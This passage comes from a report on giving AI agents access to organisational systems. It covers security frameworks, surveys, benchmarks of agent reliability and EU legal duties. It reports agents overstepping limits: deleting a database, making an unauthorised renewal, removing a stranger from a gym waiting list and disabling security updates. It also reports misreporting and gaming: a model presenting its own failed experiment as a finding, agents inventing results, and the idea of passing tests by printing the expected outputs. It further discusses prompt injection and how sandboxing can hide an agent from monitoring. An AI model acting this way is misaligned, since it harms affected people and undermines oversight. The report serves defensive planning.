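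Organisations vary widely in how quickly they can detect and contain an agent's mistakes. SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* reports that 32% of respondents in the Cequence survey could automatically detect and contain an out-of-scope action within minutes. In a Cloud Security Alliance survey sponsored by Zenity, which sells security for agents, 58% needed five hours or longer to detect and respond. Even a few minutes would have been too slow for PocketOS, where the deletion took nine seconds. Quick intervention helps with errors that accumulate, but stopping a single destructive action requires a limit that is already in place.

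### What the established scales measure

Organisations already use several scales to describe their security, but a high score doesn't necessarily mean they are ready to deploy agents. Version 2.0 of the Cybersecurity Framework from the US standards institute NIST (2024) has four tiers (Partial, Risk Informed, Repeatable and Adaptive). They describe how rigorously an organisation governs and manages cyber security risk, and NIST suggests using them to review processes and track improvements. A high tier is a reason to expect an organisation to take the risks of agents seriously, but it doesn't show that anyone there can stop an agent.

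The Zero Trust Maturity Model from CISA, the US cyber security agency, is closer to what agents require. It rates identity, devices, networks, applications and data on a scale from traditional to optimal, and it treats software as well as people as having identities. An organisation that scores well should be able to recognise an agent and check each of its requests. These checks would help against a stolen credential, but less against OpenAI's invoice agent, because its unauthorised renewal could pass a check of identity and permissions.

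Australia's Essential Eight is the most concrete of the three. It covers patching applications, updating operating systems, controlling which software can run, hardening applications, restricting Microsoft Office macros, limiting administrator privileges, requiring multi-factor authentication and keeping backups. Backups and limits on administrator privileges directly affect how much damage an agent can do, while macro settings have little effect on it. None of the eight covers whether an agent has an owner or stays within its task.

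The Australian Signals Directorate now also sees limits in this scale. In iTnews' *ASD to retire Essential Eight cyber security framework within next two years*, the directorate's head of cyber security resilience, Chris Horlyck, says the Essential Eight was designed for computers on an organisation's own premises and is poorly suited to cloud services, where provider and customer share responsibility. He also thought agents might need their own chapter in the replacement, because of prompt injection and because identities that don't belong to people have distinct access needs.

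The Australian Signals Directorate launched that replacement, *ASD Essentials*, on 15 October 2026 and is keeping both frameworks available during the transition. *ASD Essentials* has chapters on enterprise IT, industrial systems and cloud services. AI has a separate overview paper but no chapter.

Organisations will now get separate maturity ratings for different parts of their business, according to Information Age's *ASD overhauls Essential Eight with new cyber framework* (2026). This should make the ratings more useful for decisions about agents. For example, an agent that edits customer records depends on the protections around those records, and a single overall grade could hide a weakness there if security is good elsewhere.

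The new framework also puts more weight on whether security works than on whether an organisation has installed a prescribed control. Cueto (2026) reports in *ASD Essentials shifts cyber focus from controls to proof* that the insurance broker Lockton thinks this change could affect how insurers and brokers judge cyber risk. But outcomes are harder to assess than compliance with a checklist. Prins Ralston, chief executive of the Australian Computer Society, warns in the society's publication Information Age that businesses will need people with the right skills to make these judgements. The government's scheme has more than 400 registered assessors, but they concentrate on government and large companies.

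### The Illumio survey

In October 2026, Illumio published a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. *Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the survey covered ten markets. Of the respondents, 70% let AI decide and act in cases that would have needed a person's approval a year earlier. Zorz reports that 84% said they could see how AI systems access their data and systems, but only 49% could see and audit every action an agent takes. Some 62% agreed they had deployed AI tools before setting up the right safeguards.

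Illumio sells software that contains breaches by dividing networks into small segments, so it benefits if readers conclude that companies have given AI too much freedom and should invest in containment. The published results include the complaint that only 27% of respondents thought advanced AI had made this kind of segmentation more important.

Because the 84% and 49% figures come from the same respondents, at least 35% must have claimed visibility without being able to audit every action. They may have been right, since an organisation can know which databases an agent uses without having a record of each query. But that knowledge wouldn't be enough to find and reverse one bad change. By the same arithmetic, at least 21% had handed over decisions that used to need approval and could not audit everything their agents did.

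Illumio's survey is less useful as a measure of harm. Its figure of 76% of organisations with an AI-related security issue or warning sign includes cases where AI made a risky recommendation, even if nobody followed it. Two other findings are more relevant to access: 26% reported that an agent or tool had connected to systems without security approval, and 24% reported an unauthorised action.

Most respondents (69%) agreed with Illumio that limiting what AI can access is more important than predicting every threat, yet only 25% named a defined list of permitted actions as one of their two main controls. Nandakumara says this is because nobody wants to disrupt a useful agent, so organisations plan to restrict it once they understand it better, "but that day rarely comes". Illumio has an interest in the matter, but this is still a good argument for putting safeguards in place first, because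 once staff depend on an agent, any new restriction takes something away from them.

### Whether maturity has to come first

The six agencies call governance, accountability, monitoring and human oversight essential prerequisites. This requirement is too strict if it means that an organisation must be mature in every area of security before it deploys any agent. An organisation doesn't need a tested system for restoring customer records before it deploys an agent that answers questions from published product manuals.

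A general ban may also fail to keep agents out. The Cloud Security Alliance's *82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments* (2026) suggests that staff and suppliers often introduce them anyway. An organisation that postpones every official deployment until its security is mature could end up with only agents it doesn't know about. It would also have few chances to practise monitoring and stopping agents while little is at stake.

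Requiring security maturity is more convincing when applied to each system rather than to the whole organisation. Before an agent can edit customer records, the organisation should be able to identify the agent's edits, stop the agent and restore the records. This applies whether the organisation's security elsewhere is excellent or poor.

### Renting controls from a platform

A small firm may not have to build all these controls itself. A provider's platform can supply a sandbox, short-lived credentials, logs and a way to stop the agent, probably to a higher standard than a firm of ten people could manage alone.

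OpenAI divides the responsibilities according to who runs the agent. If the provider operates the platform and harness, it generally handles the infrastructure, the security of the service and the separation between customers. The customer sets the agent's access and authority, and decides who can start it and when it needs approval. A platform that stores credentials must protect them and enforce their limits, while the customer must set those limits and check that they work.

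If the customer runs the agent on its own infrastructure, it is also responsible for the credentials, access controls and running environment, while the provider only operates the model and processes the data sent to it. Mixed arrangements are easy to misread. For example, when a provider's agent uses a connector on the customer's server, the customer is still responsible for the connector. As a provider, OpenAI has an interest in how these responsibilities are divided, so a customer should check the division against its contract and ask what evidence the provider will supply after an incident.

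Organisations that rent security controls may not use them. Poireault (2026), in *Most Organizations Skip Permissions Reviews Before Deploying AI Tools*, reports a study by Syskit, which sells tools for managing Microsoft 365. The study found that only 43% of organisations with agents in Microsoft 365 had completed a permission review. Microsoft can enforce the permissions on a folder of salary records, but it can't know that an employee shared the folder with the whole company by accident. An agent with the same access as its user could then read the salaries.

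A platform's controls also cover only the platform itself. The provider may halt an agent promptly, but the wrong entries the agent made remain in the customer's accounting software. A firm that rents agents from three providers has three partial inventories, which it must combine itself. So a small firm can rent much of the security it needs, but it still needs someone who knows which agents it has and what they are for, and who has tried restoring the systems they can change.

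### Isolation that hides an agent from monitoring

Controls can also work against each other. Anthropic designed Cowork to run inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own files and processes that can access only the folders its user has shared. This protects the rest of the user's computer. But many companies also run endpoint detection software, which monitors each computer for signs of an attack. That software detects the virtual machine only as a single process, so it cannot distinguish an agent sorting invoices from one doing something it shouldn't.

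Anthropic lets administrators export a log of events afterwards, but acknowledges that this is not live monitoring. The delay may be acceptable for an agent that reorganises copies of old reports, but less so for one that can send money. The company using the agent could compensate by monitoring the points where the agent's requests leave the virtual machine, since payments and messages have to pass through them, but it would still see little of what the agent does with the files inside.

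Anthropic accepted less isolation for local connectors, the programs that link Cowork to other software on the computer. It moved them out of the virtual machine, partly because they had been harder to audit inside it. Administrators now have to decide which connectors to trust, much as they do with other installed software.

The six agencies recommend both isolating agents and monitoring all their operations, including internal processes. A company could get full marks on a checklist that scores the two separately, even if its sandbox and monitoring product don't work together. Staff could detect this problem by having an agent perform a harmless forbidden action inside the sandbox and checking whether anyone receives an alert.

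Logging every prompt and document helps an investigator understand why an agent acted, but it also creates another store of sensitive data to protect. OpenAI suggests keeping the details of decisions and references to the content, and removing or masking sensitive content where possible.

### Two firms with the same faulty agent

Two firms might give an agent the same permission to merge duplicate customer records. The first has 40 employees and no security certification. It rents a customer database that keeps a history of changes, and its agent has its own identity and a named owner. The second has 3,000 employees, a security certification and a security department. Its agent uses a supervisor's account with a key that never expires, and the firm backs up the database every midnight.

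At ten in the morning, an update makes both agents treat customers with the same name as one person. Each agent wrongly merges four records a minute. The small firm's alert for unusual numbers of merges goes off after ten minutes, and five minutes later the owner has stopped the agent and revoked its token. By then the agent has made 60 wrong merges. The owner finds them by filtering the history by the agent's identity, and reverses them before lunch.

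The large firm has no such alert. In a survey of 600 security chiefs by the security vendor Trellix, detection and response took 15 hours on average (Pogorelec, 2026, *Most companies count AI agents as insiders*). If the large firm takes that long, its agent will continue until one the next morning and make 3,600 wrong merges. The latest backup, from midnight, will already contain 3,360 of them. Restoring the previous night's backup would erase a day of genuine changes, and the firm can't use the log to separate the agent's merges from the supervisor's own work. Disabling the supervisor's account would also interrupt every other program that uses it.

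All the figures except the 15 hours are invented, and the small firm's alert happened to be suited to catching this error. If the agent had made one wrong merge a day, either firm might have taken months to notice. The small firm would still have found the errors easier to repair, because its history identifies the agent's changes however old they are.

The small firm's advantage shrinks if the agent can also email each customer a copy of the merged record. The agent would have sent 60 messages containing someone else's details before the small firm stopped it, and 3,600 before the large firm did. The small firm could still correct its database, but it couldn't get the emails back.

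## Task complexity and the reliability of agents

Monitoring and backups limit the damage from an agent's mistakes, but how often it makes them depends largely on the task. People call tasks complex for several reasons, some of which have little to do with whether the tasks are safe to delegate, so giving agents the simple tasks and keeping the complex ones for people is not always a sound policy.

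### Five parts of complexity

*Intelligent AI Delegation*, by Google DeepMind researchers Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), lists complexity as one of eleven characteristics of a task. For a decision about access, it helps to break complexity into five parts.

An agent has more chances to go wrong when a task has more steps, and it has to decide more for itself when the goal is vague. An agent told to "pay invoice 1182" has almost nothing to decide, while one told to "sort out our overdue invoices" must decide whom to pay, whom to chase and what to write off. Bad results are also more likely to go unnoticed when the work is hard to check. Tomašev and colleagues point out that a mathematical proof can be given to an untrusted agent because a program can verify it, whereas open-ended research needs either a trusted agent or expensive supervision.

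Exposure to untrusted material is the amount of what the agent reads that could have come from an outsider, who may have planted a prompt injection in it. Finally, each system the task involves usually requires another credential and may open another path for private data to leave the organisation.

The complexity of a task does not determine how serious a mistake would be. Deleting a database takes only one step, but doing it in error can cause major data loss.

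These parts can vary independently. Suppose an agent spends a night converting a company's 2,000 test scripts to a new version of a programming language. It works on a copy of the code, in a sandbox with no outside connection. The next morning, an employee forwards the agent an email in which a supplier gives new bank details, and asks it to update the supplier's record.

| | Converting the scripts | Changing the bank details |
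|---|---|---|
| Steps | Many thousands | Two: read the email, edit the record |
| Goal | Exact: each script gives the same results as before | Exact: the record matches the email |
| Checking | A program compares old and new results | Someone has to phone the supplier |
| Untrusted material | None, as the company's own staff wrote the scripts | The email, which anyone could have sent |
| Systems | One copy of the code | Email and supplier records, which payments rely on |

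If an agent converts a copy of a company's scripts and the conversion goes badly, the company can throw the copy away. An agent could pass a check against the old results by writing scripts that just print them, but running the scripts on fresh data would expose that. If an employee asks an agent to update payment details from an email that came from a fraudster, the company's next payment goes to the fraudster, even though the agent did exactly what the employee asked. A better model would help only if something in the email revealed the fraud.

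### Small error rates over many steps

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has about a 37% chance of completing a 100-step task, if its errors are independent and the task succeeds only when every step does. For n steps, the chance is 0.99ⁿ. If the agent gets each step right 99.9% of the time, its chance of completing 100 steps rises to about 90%. To complete the task 99% of the time, it would need to get 99.99% of its steps right.

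An agent that makes a mistake in 1% of its steps looks excellent in a short demonstration, but it has a less than even chance of completing 69 steps without a mistake.

Real agents don't follow this calculation exactly, partly because they can notice and repair errors. When a coding agent breaks something, it sees a test fail, reads the error message and tries again. If an agent catches and repairs nine errors in ten, its effective error rate falls from 1% to 0.1% per step, and its chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. But an agent can only repair an error if it gets some sign of it, such as a failed test, and filing an expense under the wrong category usually produces none. Some errors, such as emailing the wrong customer, can't be undone even if the agent notices them immediately.

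Errors also cluster, because one misreading early in a task can affect everything after it. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks of 100 steps each and makes 100 errors. If the errors are independent, they spoil about 63 tasks. If they come ten to a task, they spoil only ten. The average error rate is the same in both cases, though each of those ten tasks will be much harder to correct.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives evidence that an agent's successes and failures cluster by task. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, normally runs an agent six times on each task. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent using GPT-5, now an old model, succeeded about half the time. But it succeeded every time on about a third of these tasks and failed every time on another third. If each run had been a coin toss, only about 3% of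 the tasks would have given the same result six times.

For some tasks, running the agent again is pointless, and a second agent built on the same model may well fail at the same point. But an organisation may be able to find out which tasks an agent handles reliably if it keeps a record of the agent's results on them.

When several agents work together, one error can make the next more likely. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies describe a hypothetical system in which a small coordination flaw makes agents keep replanning and handing each other unclear sub-tasks until the system runs short of resources. Some agents then make up results, and others accept them as true. A calculation that treats errors as independent would overestimate the reliability of such a system.

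### What METR's task lengths measure

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of how much work an agent can do. METR pays skilled people to attempt a set of tasks and records how long they take. It then runs an agent on the same tasks and fits a curve showing how the agent's success rate falls as the human time rises. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve predicts that the agent will succeed in half its attempts. It measures task difficulty, not how long the agent can work unattended. When agents succeed, they usually finish several times faster than people.

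The suite that METR (2026) introduced in January contained 228 tasks, of which only 31 took people eight hours or longer. By May 2026 these tasks were almost too easy to measure the best models, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. On 20 November 2026, METR published new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adding much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of task that models can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months, which would make it about ten times longer in a year.

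The trend is more certain than the time horizon estimated for any one model. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were systematically wrong by as much as one person typically differs from another, so a 40-hour horizon could be anywhere between 17 and 92 hours.

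The time a task takes people is also an uneven guide to how hard it is for an agent. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed the results of 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were nearly as hard for AI as tasks taking 30. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with time. Progressing from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was therefore a much smaller improvement than progressing from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, although task length increased tenfold in both cases.

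An agent with a 50% horizon of one week fails half the time on tasks that would take a person a week, so that horizon does not make it safe to hand over a week's work. Few organisations would accept that failure rate from a payroll clerk. METR also reports an 80% horizon but not a 99% horizon, because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

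The tasks are also tidier than most jobs. The suite that METR described in most detail consists mainly of software engineering, machine learning and cyber security tasks, each self-contained and with a clear test of success. The people whose times serve as the human baseline are new to the material, so they take longer than an employee who knows the project. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks and scored substantially lower when people judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests.

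The gap may be very large. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), the commentator Ramez Naam compares METR-style estimates with figures that OpenAI and Google have released about real work inside their companies. At 80% success, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam derived those estimates from other benchmark scores, so the ratios don't measure an error in METR's own results. The companies may also measure task length differently from METR. Still, differences in method would have to be enormous to explain the whole gap.

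Another limitation of using a horizon to decide on access is that it doesn't measure how much harm failures cause. An agent that gives up and reports a problem counts as a failure, just like one that deletes a database, so two agents with the same horizon could differ greatly in the harm they do when they fail.

### Work that no program can check

The research group Epoch AI tests agents on tasks from its own staff's work. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that in October 2026 Epoch gave six models 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. The models had to find the relevant background and use tools, as an employee would. Staff scored the results with a rubric, a list of what they would expect from a colleague, and 100% meant that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*,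 report that the highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work.

Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. An organisation choosing between them would not have seen this difference in Epoch's index of benchmark scores, where the two roughly tie.

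An agent that scores 65% may have done less than two-thirds of the work, since it may have met the easier requirements and missed the ones that take most of an employee's time. In October, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and allowed them too little text to work with, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart when asked for a graphic in Epoch's style. Anyone can see that a chart is cluttered, but finding the mistake in the experiment requires going back over how the agent set it up.

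Eleven tasks from one research group are a small sample, and the selection puts the models at a disadvantage. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task, which it now partly automates, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt. The remaining tasks are those that models had not yet mastered, so it is less surprising that the models failed all of them.

A broader test also shows rapid improvement from a low base. The Remote Labor Index consists of real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis. Human evaluators judge whether the agent's work is at least as good as a paid professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent, using Claude Fable 5, met this standard on 15.8% of projects in July 2026, up from 2.5% for the best agent when the index began. Stronger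 models have come out since.

In METR's new open-ended tasks, models designed tests of AI systems, but METR's staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Part of the explanation is how developers train models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and the training process strengthens the behaviour that led to good scores. This works well for code and mathematics, where a program can score millions of attempts. It is much harder to apply to choosing a research direction, because it may take years to find out whether the choice was right.

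If nobody could write a quick automatic check for training a model on a task, an organisation probably can't write one to monitor an agent doing that task. Agents therefore tend to be least reliable on the work where their mistakes are hardest to spot.

An agent's omissions are especially easy to miss because checking each statement in its answer won't reveal them. *DAYJOB* (2026), a benchmark for tax work from Surge AI, which sells training data and tests to AI developers, describes one such case. A homeowner who moved out of her flat in August 2024 asks whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. To exclude up to $250,000 of the gain from tax, she must have lived there for two of the five years before the sale. The agent correctly replies that either date would qualify, but it doesn't mention that she would lose the exemption around the end of August 2027, which would matter if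 the sale fell through and she needed another buyer.

### A place in a gym class

On 10 August 2026, ABC News reported that an AI assistant had made unapproved changes in an Australian booking system to book gym classes for its user further ahead than the gym allowed. The agent also removed another customer from a waiting list. In a notice the next day, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) said that the user had not explicitly approved the removal and that the agent could not reverse it.

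A short, harmless-sounding request for a place in a class describes only the result. It leaves out everything the user takes for granted, including that other people should keep their places in the queue, which a person would hardly think to say. An agent looking for any way to get the booking can treat removing a rival as one more available step.

The directorate calls this specification gaming, which means finding a shortcut that technically achieves the goal but conflicts with what the user wanted. Its earlier guidance with the other agencies gives the example of an agent that is told to maximise a system's uptime and turns off security updates because they require a restart.

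A more exact request, such as "Book a place if one is free, otherwise put me on the waiting list", would have helped by covering both outcomes and leaving less for the agent to invent. But nobody can list every unacceptable shortcut, and the agent might still ignore the instruction. The booking system could have prevented the problem, whatever the agent tried, by blocking one customer's account from altering another customer's place. The directorate therefore directs part of its advice to organisations that run online services, warning them that agents may find and exploit weaknesses at speed and scale.

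In this case, a company whose agents use other firms' websites might see from its own controls only that the agent visited a permitted site and made a booking. The person harmed is a stranger to the company, and the company depends on the website's owner to have built the right limits.

### The tasks that gain most need the widest access

Organisations have used conventional software for decades for work with fixed rules and structured inputs. Agents add the most value in work that fixed rules can't cover, which is also where they need the most access to an organisation's systems.

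A customer might write that half an order never arrived, that the replacement went to an old address, and that someone on the phone promised a refund. To resolve this, an agent has to read the email, the order history, the courier's records and notes of the call, and perhaps issue a refund and correct the address. An employee might spend an hour on this, so delegating it could save considerable time. But the goal is vague, the email comes from outside the organisation, the work covers at least four systems, and only someone who repeats the investigation can tell whether the refund was right. Because nobody knows at the start which records the agent will need, organisations may be tempted to give it access to all of them.

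Tomašev and colleagues note that tasks requiring a lot of background expose more private information. They add that high-consequence work may need such costly monitoring that it would be cheaper to use a person. If a supervisor has to spend 50 minutes checking an investigation that would take a person an hour, the company saves ten minutes and takes on the risk of giving an agent access to its customer records.

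Dividing the task can relieve some of this pressure. One agent could investigate with permission only to read that customer's records, then fill in a form proposing a refund, which a payment system accepts only up to a fixed amount. A planted instruction in the email could still distort the proposal, but it couldn't send money to an arbitrary account. This works because the investigation ends before the action begins. It works less well for repairing a failing computer system, where each attempted fix reveals the next problem and the agent has to keep switching between reading and making changes.

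Useful tasks also don't always require broad access. Converting the 2,000 scripts could save weeks of work, and the agent needs only a copy of the code. The task is long but otherwise simple. As models improve, agents will be able to do more tasks of this kind because they will complete more steps without a mistake. They may also get better at interpreting vague goals. But better models won't change how many systems a complaint involves or who wrote the email.

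### Removing the task or automating it with rules

Before choosing an agent for repetitive work, an organisation should ask whether the work needs doing. The Australian Signals Directorate and the other agencies advise considering the full range of solutions, including reducing or eliminating low-value processes, because these may carry less risk than an agent. A company that pays travelling staff a fixed daily allowance doesn't need an agent to read their meal receipts. If nobody reads a weekly status report, cancelling it is safer than giving an agent access to every department's files to write it. Some processes have to stay, for example because the tax authorities want the receipts, but an agent can make a pointless process so easy to run that nobody questions it.

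The agencies consider agents suited to repetitive, well-defined, low-risk tasks. This is a sensible way to limit harm, but it leaves agents with much of the work that ordinary automation already does well. If someone can write down the rules, the inputs arrive in a fixed format and a person can deal with the exceptions, a conventional program is usually the better choice. It gives the same result for the same input, so its developers can test it thoroughly and correct a fault once. It also doesn't follow instructions typed into an invoice's comments box. In OpenAI's invoice example, the conventional program stopped at the subscription renewal, as the company needed it to.

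A program is a worse choice when the inputs vary too much for anyone to write rules, or when the task is so rare that writing them would take longer than doing the work. A rule that misreads a date format will also misread every such date, without flagging an error, until someone notices. Long lists of exceptions are hard to maintain, and as they grow, an agent that can read an ordinary letter may eventually make fewer mistakes than a program with 400 rules for letters.

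An agent can help to write a program for a routine task instead of doing the task itself. A company that needs to rearrange a sales spreadsheet every Monday could give an agent access to live sales data and let it do the work each week. Or the agent could write a script once, using made-up data, for a developer to test and run every Monday without the agent. The agent then never has access to the real figures, and the developer reviews one piece of code instead of 52 spreadsheets a year.

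Many tasks need interpretation at only a few points. In the earlier calculation, an agent that got each of 100 steps right 99% of the time finished the task about 37% of the time. If conventional code reliably handles 95 of those steps and the agent handles only the five that need judgement, such as reading a letter, the chance of success rises to about 95%. The agent then needs access only to what those five steps require.

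## What laws and regulators require before an agent may act

An organisation may have no legal right to let an agent act, even if the agent is reliable, has narrow tools and is closely monitored. Few laws mention agents. Most of the relevant rules concern what an organisation decides about people, whose data it uses and who is responsible for its conduct, and they apply whether an employee, ordinary software or an agent does the work.

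Some laws bar or limit automated decisions, while others require human oversight or records. Privacy rules restrict who may see data, which limits what an agent may read. Financial regulators may expect a named person to answer for the results. An agent that assesses mortgage applications could face all of these requirements, while one that tidies a company's own product photos might face none.

### Decisions an agent may not make alone

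Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This covers an agent that refuses someone a loan, but not one that chooses which product photo a shopper sees first.

An organisation can still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. The conditions are stricter for sensitive data such as health records. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened the country's version of these rules. It allows more automated decisions as long as similar safeguards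 are in place, and keeps the tighter restriction mainly for sensitive data.

Article 22 still applies to a decision if an employee simply approves whatever the agent proposes. European data protection regulators expect the reviewer to consider the case properly and to have the authority and competence to change the result.

The law may also treat an agent as making a decision when it appears only to give advice. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that sells credit scores. SCHUFA argued that the lenders made the decisions, but the court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. So if a lender removes an agent's power to change accounts and lets it only recommend refusals, the agent can do less damage, but the lender's legal position may not have changed.

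The GDPR also requires an organisation to assess the impact on people before it deploys an agent, if the agent's use of their data is likely to put their rights at high risk. The organisation may use only the personal data that its purpose requires. This second duty resembles least privilege, although it protects the people the data describes more than the organisation that holds it.

### When the EU AI Act treats an agent as high-risk

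The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems mainly by their purpose. Its strictest requirements, short of a ban, apply to "high-risk" systems. An agent can be high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that needs an outside safety assessment under the EU laws listed in Annex I. It can also be high-risk if it has one of the uses listed in Annex III. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview includes sorting CVs and scoring people's credit among its examples.

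An agent that ranks job applicants is therefore high-risk, but one that books the interview rooms is not. Annex III includes judging whether a person is creditworthy but expressly leaves out detecting financial fraud. Agents that repair code or pay suppliers usually fall outside the class too, even if a mistake could cost millions, because the Act is meant to protect people's health, safety and fundamental rights. An organisation therefore can't use the legal class to measure how much damage an agent could do.

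Some systems with a listed use fall outside the class because they pose no significant risk, for example because they only do a narrow procedural task such as converting CVs to a standard format. The supplier has to document why the exception applies. The exception doesn't cover systems that profile people, that is, use their data to evaluate them.

The law firm Arthur Cox also concludes from the Commission's draft guidance on classification that human oversight doesn't take a system out of the high-risk class, because high-risk systems must have it anyway. The firm adds that complex or agentic systems are classified as a whole, so a company could not avoid the rules by having one agent collect CVs, another extract the applicants' skills and a third rank them.

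The Act gives most duties to the provider, which develops a system or has it developed and supplies it under its own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system. Classification depends on the system's intended purpose, which the provider sets through its instructions, contracts and advertising. Office agents are therefore hard to classify, since suppliers often advertise them as able to do almost anything.

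The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) classify a system as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the advertisements show the agent shortlisting job candidates. Read literally, this could give deployer duties to a company that bought the agent only to sort invoices. The final guidelines may avoid this strange result, but a buyer has good reason to ask how the supplier has classified the product.

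A deployer can also become a provider without writing any software. Suppose a supplier clearly excludes recruitment from its agent's purpose, but a customer sets the agent up to shortlist candidates. This new purpose makes the system high-risk, so the customer may take on the provider's much heavier duties. The change may need no new permissions if the agent could already open the folder of CVs.

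The July 2026 amendment to the Act mentions "Agentic AI" only in a list of codes for the kinds of technology that an assessment body is competent to check. Being on that list doesn't make agents high-risk.

### Logs, oversight and the deployer's duties

*Article 12* of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to be technically able to record events automatically throughout its life. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor how the system operates, but the article does not prevent the system from taking any action.

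*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that the usual logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors are not enough when people and AI work together. Many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or overseers who fail to step in, and a list of tool calls won't show any of these. Regulators may not interpret Article 12 so broadly, but the argument is sound advice for investigators, because a log can show that an employee approved a refusal without showing what the employee saw.

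The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, notice when something is wrong, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system in a safe state. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

Article 14 requires oversight to match the risk, the level of autonomy and the context, but it does not generally require a person to approve each action. A high-risk agent may therefore act on its own in many cases, as long as someone can intervene effectively. It would be hard to argue that this condition is met if an agent sends 500 rejection letters before its overseer has read the first.

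Deployers have their own duties under the European Commission's *Article 26*. They must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend it and inform the provider and the authorities. They must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose requires it. Employers must tell workers before using such a system on them, and deployers must also tell people who are the subject of its decisions.

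The duty to suspend may be the most demanding of these when granting access. A deployer can meet it only if it can stop the agent and continue the work without it. A company that dismissed its recruiters when it installed the agent would be under strong pressure to leave the agent running even if it was faulty.

### Which duties already apply

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. A few days before, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), often called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them, citing late technical standards and unprepared national authorities. The rest of the timetable changed less.

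| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Eight bans, including social scoring and most emotion recognition at work; duty to support staff's AI literacy |
| 2 August 2026 | Most transparency duties, such as telling people they are dealing with an AI system |
| 2 December 2026 | A ninth ban, on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent or child abuse material; marking of AI-generated content by older systems |
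| 2 December 2027 | Articles 12, 14 and 26 for the uses listed in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | The same articles for products covered by Annex I |

In December 2026, an EU company can deploy an agent that ranks job applicants without yet having to meet Articles 12, 14 and 26. It must still comply with Article 22 of the GDPR, which the amendment leaves in place, and with employment and discrimination law. The amendment also softened the literacy duty. Organisations must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

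Systems already in use before the new dates are exempt from the high-risk duties until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The exemption depends on when the first unit of a type and model reached the market, so a company can still benefit if it buys an older system after the new dates. The exemption is a poor basis for planning because suppliers of agents change their models and tools so often that few designs are likely to stay the same for long.

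### One camera system under three kinds of rule

The AI Act can forbid one action within a system, allow another only with approval, and require only a record of a third. Suppose a company in the EU wants an agent to watch the cameras at its office entrance. Suppose too that it has the legal ground the GDPR separately requires for using people's biometric data, though a private firm may struggle to find one.

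The Act already bans emotion recognition at work, except for medical and safety uses, so the agent may not infer from employees' faces whether they are angry or bored. An approval step would not make this legal, so the company should not give the agent a tool for it.

Once Article 14 applies, a company whose agent matches a visitor to a watch list may not act on the match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The agent can search the list, but the tool that locks the door or calls a guard must stay blocked until both confirmations arrive. Exceptions exist for police, migration and border control, where the law may treat two checks as disproportionate.

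For the search itself, Article 12 requires only a log. The log must include when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, which image produced the match and who verified the match. The agent can search without waiting for anyone, as long as the system keeps this log.

### Health records in the United States

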